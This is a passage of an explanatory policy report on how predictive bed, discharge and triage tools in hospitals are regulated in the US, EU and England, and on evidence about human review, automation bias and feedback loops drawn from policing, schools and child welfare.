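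1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The revised document is guidance, which describes how the agency intends to apply the law but does not bind companies.

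A ranked discharge list is hard to classify. Prioritised lists of treatment or diagnostic options typically meet the third condition, according to CITI Program, a provider of compliance training. But those lists rank options for one patient, whereas a discharge list ranks patients against one another. The list looks administrative if its maker says it helps staff decide whose transport to book first, but it looks like advice about treatment if the maker says it identifies patients who are fit to leave. In that case, staff would need to be able to check the basis for the advice, which is hard when a score depends on 200 variables, as in the Oxford model.

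Under the new guidance, the FDA is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, such as admitting a patient, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge this. The condition is easy to meet for a patient who clearly needs intensive care. But a borderline patient, whom one doctor would admit and another would send home, has two appropriate options, so the leniency shouldn't apply to the cases in which bed pressure matters most.

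Lawyers disagree about how the FDA now treats software for urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency dropped its discussion of time-critical decisions and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and concludes that companies can sell more software without device review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth, on the grounds that professionals in a hurry can't review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's reading is more convincing because it accounts for the new text as well as the deletion. On that reading, software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but the term probably covers advice to an emergency doctor with a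 breathless patient and probably doesn't cover advice at nine in the morning about who might leave by evening.

Companies have another reason to call a product administrative. Congress gave the FDA a procedure to bring excluded decision support software back under device law if the agency finds it likely to cause serious harm. That procedure does not cover administrative software, though the FDA can still regulate any software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device.

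The FDA considers each function of a product separately. GE HealthCare's CareIntellect, for example, forecasts occupancy and recommends actions to charge nurses. The forecasting could be exempt even if the agency decided to regulate the recommendations.

### The federal rule that covered bed forecasts

A separate agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health records. Its HTI-1 rule required certified records to display information about the predictive tools that came with them. ONC defined these tools broadly. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2023), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists models that predict hospital bed capacity among those covered.

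Many commenters on the draft asked ONC to leave out administrative tools. ONC refused because algorithms that don't directly support medical decisions, such as those for scheduling, can still affect the care people receive. It therefore rejected the distinction between operations and medicine that Congress had written into device law.

From January 2025, users could look up 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including its developer and funder, its intended patients, its training data, its performance, and the developer's plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to analyse risks such as unfairness and publish a summary of how they managed them.

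The rule required this information only for tools supplied by the record's developer, so it did not cover software that a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere. Its definition also excluded simulations that run on figures a planner types in. The rule set no minimum accuracy, and if the information did not exist, a developer could leave some attributes blank, including evidence of how a tool had performed at the hospital using it.

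In late 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, "fully remove" the requirements for this information, often called a model card. The final rule cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). But it still removes the model card requirements and the duty to manage risk. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026.

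Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and govern software.

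The argument for FDA oversight is weakest for bed forecasts, because Congress excluded administrative software from the agency's ordinary review. That leaves the discrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools that support clinical decisions. The health department has said this duty does not cover tools for purposes such as patient scheduling and staffing, so it probably does not cover bed forecasts either.

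A discharge list that determines which patients get a case manager is more closely connected to care. But the duty to look for risky tools covers those with inputs that measure characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The Chicago model used postcodes, which can reflect race but are not a listed input, so a hospital that searched for the listed inputs could miss it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

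### Europe's rules for triage

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting its course. Under guidance from the EU's device regulators, the software must also process data for the benefit of individual patients, which an occupancy forecast doesn't do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

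The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI in devices that need independent assessment and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The admission recommendation could qualify under either heading. A discharge list for a general ward is not emergency triage, so it would probably be high-risk only if it were part of such a device or were one itself.

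Another entry in the Act covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. If a public hospital refused a patient a bed because of a system's output, she might argue that this entry covers the system. That argument is harder for a discharge list, because an early discharge changes how long she receives a service rather than whether she is entitled to it.

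A hospital using a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. They must be able to disregard its output or stop it, and the system's design must help them stay alert to automation bias. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. These logs could provide some of the records that Xie and colleagues recommend, though the Act does not require a hospital to record what staff would have done without the prediction.

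None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for triage and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. An emergency department could start using a triage model in early 2027 and run it for most of a year before the first of these duties took effect.

### England's clinical safety standards

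England has two safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The officer keeps a log of hazards and approves a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

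This approach suits a bed forecast because a hazard log starts from what could go wrong. One entry might describe a forecast that is too high, leading a ward to discharge patients early and a patient to deteriorate at home. The hospital would then have to record how likely this was and what it had done to prevent it, such as requiring a medical review before any discharge prompted by the forecast. Another entry could cover a forecast that is too low and leaves the hospital short of nurses.

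But the standards apply mainly to systems that influence patients' care in or near real time, so whether they cover a forecast again depends on how it is classified. They might not cover a forecast of admissions weeks ahead, like NHS England's, but there is a good case that they cover a four-hour forecast that managers use to hold beds.

NHS guidance on AI adds checks on software before a hospital buys it. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which four national bodies run together, explains to hospitals which rules apply. A forecast can pass all these checks without anyone testing whether it causes early discharges, because that harm appears only after staff begin to act on the forecast.

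### What hospitals check for themselves

Because administrative tools get so little outside review, much depends on each hospital's own checks. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias, which is about 40% and 29% of all the hospitals surveyed.

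ONC's analysis of the association's 2024 survey found higher figures. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and among those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the increase may be because the two analyses counted evaluations differently. Both relied on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital that had tested one model once could truthfully report checking its models.

Checking locally matters because a model can perform much worse at one hospital than its developer reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from the health-record company Epic on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. One of Hartford's discharge models, an operational tool rather than a clinical one, also performed poorly at other hospitals.

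In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary recommendations on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The two groups advise hospitals to set up a formal governance structure, tell patients about AI where appropriate, monitor tools after introducing them, assess bias, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. URAC, another accreditor, launched a voluntary programme for developers and users of healthcare AI the same month.

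A hospital can also use its contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital that depends on one supplier may have to accept whatever it is offered, and is less likely to employ anyone who could check the answers.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

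Companies and regulators often rely on a person to catch a model's errors. Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, gives some idea of how much a reviewer can change. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

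These reviewers had a reason to look at each case because it came to them undecided. With discharge alerts, however, a doctor who reviews only the patients with alerts can catch a premature discharge but will not notice someone who is ready to leave and has no alert.

People can also follow bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and fell by 11.3 points when the model was deliberately biased, for example tending to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly help them.

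The clinicians had the patient's history, examination findings and X-ray, and the biased model still misled them. A bed manager with a list of 30 names has less information and usually isn't a doctor. But these were written cases with no real patients at stake, and staff who use a tool every day may learn when to distrust it.

In other settings, staff usually ignore computer alerts. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often right, but doctors who dismiss alerts all day can also dismiss one that matters. Hartford accepted some of this risk when it lowered its thresholds, which produced more false alerts.

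Time pressure could make either problem worse. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images with and without AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Charge nurses preparing for a bed meeting do different work, so the finding may not apply to them.

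A more basic difficulty is that the charge nurse may not have time to review every prediction. If a ward has 30 patients and a proper check of the notes takes four minutes per patient, reviewing every prediction takes two hours. A nurse who starts at eight and has a bed meeting at nine can check only half of them before the meeting. A policy that requires "human review" doesn't solve this unless the hospital also gives the nurse more time or shortens the list.

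Even small obstacles change what people look at. Kim, Tong and Peden (2020) asked doctors to manage admissions to a simulated hospital unit. When the doctors had to type a password to see how many beds were full, they made most of their decisions without looking and tended to leave more beds empty.

Human review helps when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as the unrecorded observations that improved the simulated rule for intensive care. In Toronto, clinicians disagreed with about a third of CHARTwatch's alerts, but that figure doesn't show how often the clinicians were right.

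It is hard to tell whether a nurse was right to override a discharge prediction. A patient predicted to leave on Thursday will stay if she rejects the prediction and leave if she accepts it, so the record makes either decision look correct. To judge the decision, another clinician would have to read the notes up to Thursday morning without knowing what the model predicted or what the nurse decided.

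The override rate alone is also ambiguous, because a ward that overrides 2% of predictions might have an excellent model or staff who have stopped checking it. The hospital could learn more by comparing rates on quiet and crowded days. If patients are equally ill on both, but staff reject 20% of early discharge dates when the ward is quiet and 5% when it is full, they are probably accepting some dates they would otherwise reject because beds are short.

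### Who can stop a forecast, and who hears about harm?

American hospitals must report to the manufacturer when a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury, and must also report deaths to the FDA. These requirements don't apply to software that isn't a device. A hospital could discover that its occupancy forecast had led wards to send patients home too early, and correct the forecast without having to tell the FDA or other hospitals that use the same product.

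England has a national service for recording patient safety events, and staff can use it whatever the software's legal status. But someone has to connect the event to the forecast. A nurse who admits a patient for the second time in a week can see that the first discharge was too early, but probably can't see that a forecast of 410 patients prompted it. The hospital would need to store the forecast with its record of the early discharges so that an investigator could find it later.

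Every hospital also needs to decide who can switch a forecast off. The clinical site manager is probably the right person, since they already control beds at night and a governance committee that meets monthly can't respond to a faulty forecast at three in the morning. Once the forecast is off, staff could go back to a rolling average. If the software sends recommendations directly to charge nurses, the site manager also has to be able to withdraw any that wards have already received.

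Patients often have no way of knowing that a forecast affected their care. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to tell patients when a system it lists as high-risk, such as one used for emergency triage, helps make decisions about them, and will give patients a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. These requirements don't cover an ordinary occupancy forecast. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with a health service or treatment, but it is unclear whether predicting the number of free beds counts.

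A notice that the hospital "uses AI to manage capacity" would not help the woman with pneumonia much. She needs to know whether her doctors think she is well enough to leave, whether a shortage of beds affected her discharge date, and whom to ask if she disagrees. Staff can answer those questions without explaining the model, if they know the answers.

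## Do the same failures appear in other institutions that act on forecasts?

Police forces, schools and child welfare agencies also act on forecasts and then record what happens. In simulations, patrols that follow crime forecasts keep returning to the same neighbourhoods. A dropout warning system in Wisconsin predicted well but had no clear effect on graduation. The evidence on a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania is more encouraging, partly because staff could overrule the tool, though researchers disagree about its effect on racial disparities.

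### Patrols that generate their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers record more crime where they spend more time, so their patrols affect later forecasts.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial predictive policing product, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They compared its suggestions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health and census data. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, even though drug use was much more widespread.

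*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day a police chief draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the chief adds another ball of the same colour.

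Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but B's share eventually approaches 100%. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split depends on luck and the urn's initial contents, so the police never learn that the rates are the same.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives B about 54% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers go to A nine days in ten, the software should ignore nine in ten of the crimes they discover there. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates. But the simulations were built on the assumption that officers discover crime, and residents report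 it, in proportion to how much occurs. The correction might fail if they don't.

None of this is field evidence. Oakland's police turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, and The Markup (2021) attributes the shortage of independent field studies to companies' refusal to release their raw data. Researchers who included PredPol's founders did run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers used the software's predictions and days when they used an analyst's. This comparison can't detect a loop that builds up over years, because the predictions on both kinds of day draw on the same crime records.

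A hospital's occupancy count is more like residents' reports, since it includes every patient in a bed, whatever the forecast was. Occupancy forecasts are therefore unlikely to create this kind of runaway feedback loop. The search for early discharges is more like a patrol. If a discharge team keeps visiting the ward where it found the most patients last month, it will find more there and miss patients who are ready to leave other wards. This loop would probably weaken by itself, because new patients would quickly fill the freed beds and few would be ready to leave for several days. This is an inference from the urn model rather than a finding from hospitals.

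### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted whether middle school pupils would finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders, typically aged 13 or 14, and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

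A high-risk label is meant to bring the pupil extra help and so prove the prediction wrong. To test whether it did, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system calculated a range for each pupil's chance of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the top of that range was below 78.5%. Pupils at 78.4% and 78.6% were almost identical, but only those at 78.4% got the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should reflect the label's effect.

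Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.0-point fall to an 11.6-point rise. The label may have done nothing or helped a great deal, since five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, who were not the ones at greatest risk.

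It is hard to find out why the effect wasn't clearer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help that followed. A hospital that records its discharge predictions but not what staff did in response would have the same problem.

The scores were also poorly calibrated. White pupils with a predicted 35% chance of graduating on time had about an 80% chance. Effective help could make predictions too low, but this gap is far larger than the estimated effect of the label. Non-white pupils with the same 80% chance had a predicted chance of about 60%. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk, much as the Chicago discharge model would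 have favoured patients from richer areas.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions at all. They trained one model only on information about schools and districts, and another that also used pupils' own records. Among the 11% of pupils that each model ranked at highest risk, 68% of the first model's group graduated on time, compared with 61% of the second's. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so help that raised each selected pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would produce about 360 extra graduates a year with either model. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools.

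A hospital could similarly fix a shared bottleneck instead of ranking patients. If most delayed patients on a ward are waiting for the same home-care agency, the hospital might gain more by finding a second agency than by predicting which patient will leave first.

Researchers have also tested warning systems in schools through randomised trials, which apparently hasn't yet been done for discharge predictions. In 2014 the US Department of Education began a trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students, in which about half the schools introduced a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether the systems help more students graduate.

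Schools wait years for their outcomes. Wisconsin's model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011 and 2016. A hospital knows within days whether a patient left and within a month whether they returned, so it can discover a harmful rule much sooner. But if it retrains its model often, the results of that rule also enter the model sooner. Although school counsellors' time is scarce, one pupil's diploma doesn't use up another's place, whereas a hospital bed can hold only one patient. Any evaluation in a hospital therefore has to include the next patient who gets the bed.

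### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The tool estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Under the current rules, staff investigate any report that scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or under, unless a supervisor approves an exception.

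The score could help bring about the outcome it predicts, because a court is unlikely to remove a child from a family that nobody has investigated. The county limits this by hiding the score from the investigators who visit the family. A hospital could try something similar by showing predicted discharge dates to the staff who book transport but not to the doctor who decides whether the patient is well enough to leave.

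For a time, a software fault made the tool calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so staff saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Most of the errors were small. Staff could draw on the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense. A charge nurse may know a patient just as well but have only a minute to consider each prediction.

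The evidence on race is the most disputed. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The table covers reports that staff were free to accept or reject.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
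| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been. But the county never let the tool decide alone, so the last row doesn't show the effect of introducing it. The first two rows come closer to showing that effect, and the gap is nearly the same in both.

These comparisons can change with the data and exclusions used. In an earlier analysis, the tool alone appeared 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff. After the county supplied new data and recommended different exclusions, the tool appeared 2 points less accurate than staff. The racial gap between the tool and the staff remained.

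Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found a larger benefit in 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates, which had been 10.9 points, by 3.3 points. They covered more years than Stapleton and colleagues and counted reports instead of children, which may explain some of the difference.

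The racial gap narrowed most among reports with the highest scores, most of which the tool sent for investigation by default. The gap in that group fell by 6.0 points, or 65%, and stayed lower, whereas the overall gap partly widened again. Staff also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that staff rejected but that were followed within six months by the child's removal from home fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Two of the three authors built the tool for the county, and their main estimate assumes that the racial gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

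Stapleton told the Associated Press that the county was making misleading claims about accuracy and disparity, and the county published a response disputing several points in the article. Allegheny County maintains in *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities" and puts the reduction in the investigation gap at 83% for the highest-risk reports. The 65% reduction in the 2026 paper is smaller but still substantial.

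Both sides may be partly right, because a gap can narrow without benefiting the group that was worse off. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes the narrower gap in opened cases to an increase in cases involving white children. The table above shows that staff investigated almost the same share of Black children as before. A hospital could likewise close a racial gap in how long patients wait for a case manager by making white patients wait longer, so it should report each group's figures as well as the difference between them.

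A randomised experiment in another agency provides stronger evidence that a score can help. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave staff access to a risk score for some families, chosen at random. Access reduced harm to children and narrowed racial disparities, particularly among low-risk children. It also changed what staff discussed, which suggests that the score let them concentrate on information it didn't include. Only about 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the result on race may not apply to Allegheny.

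Child welfare agencies have limited staff, but they can usually investigate one more family by adding to someone's workload. A full ward can't take one more patient that way, so its staff are under more pressure to accept a convenient prediction. The default also differs. In Allegheny, a high score leads someone to look more closely, which can be a serious intrusion for a family but leaves the next decision open. A hospital that discharged patients on their predicted date unless someone objected would be ending care by default. A closer equivalent to Allegheny would be an automatic medical review on that date, with no discharge until a doctor agreed.

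### Which safeguards have been tested?

Studies of human override in child welfare and medicine have had mixed results. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores, but American clinicians diagnosing written cases became less accurate when they saw a biased model's advice.

Randomised introduction has worked in schools and child protection, and the South Korean trial of cardiac arrest alerts uses it in hospitals.

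| Safeguard | Where researchers have evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Human override | Child welfare records; clinicians' decisions on written cases | Whether ward staff catch wrong discharge predictions |
| Randomised introduction | Schools, child protection and other hospital prediction tools | Discharge predictions |
| Default that needs a supervisor's approval to overrule | Allegheny County, before and after | A default medical review in hospitals |
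| Correcting records for where staff looked | Simulations of policing | Any institution in practice |
| Hiding the score from later decision-makers | Allegheny County does this, but the studies above don't isolate its effect | Whether it makes discharge decisions more independent |
| Recording what staff did after each prediction | Recommended by Xie and colleagues | Whether it leads hospitals to correct harmful rules |
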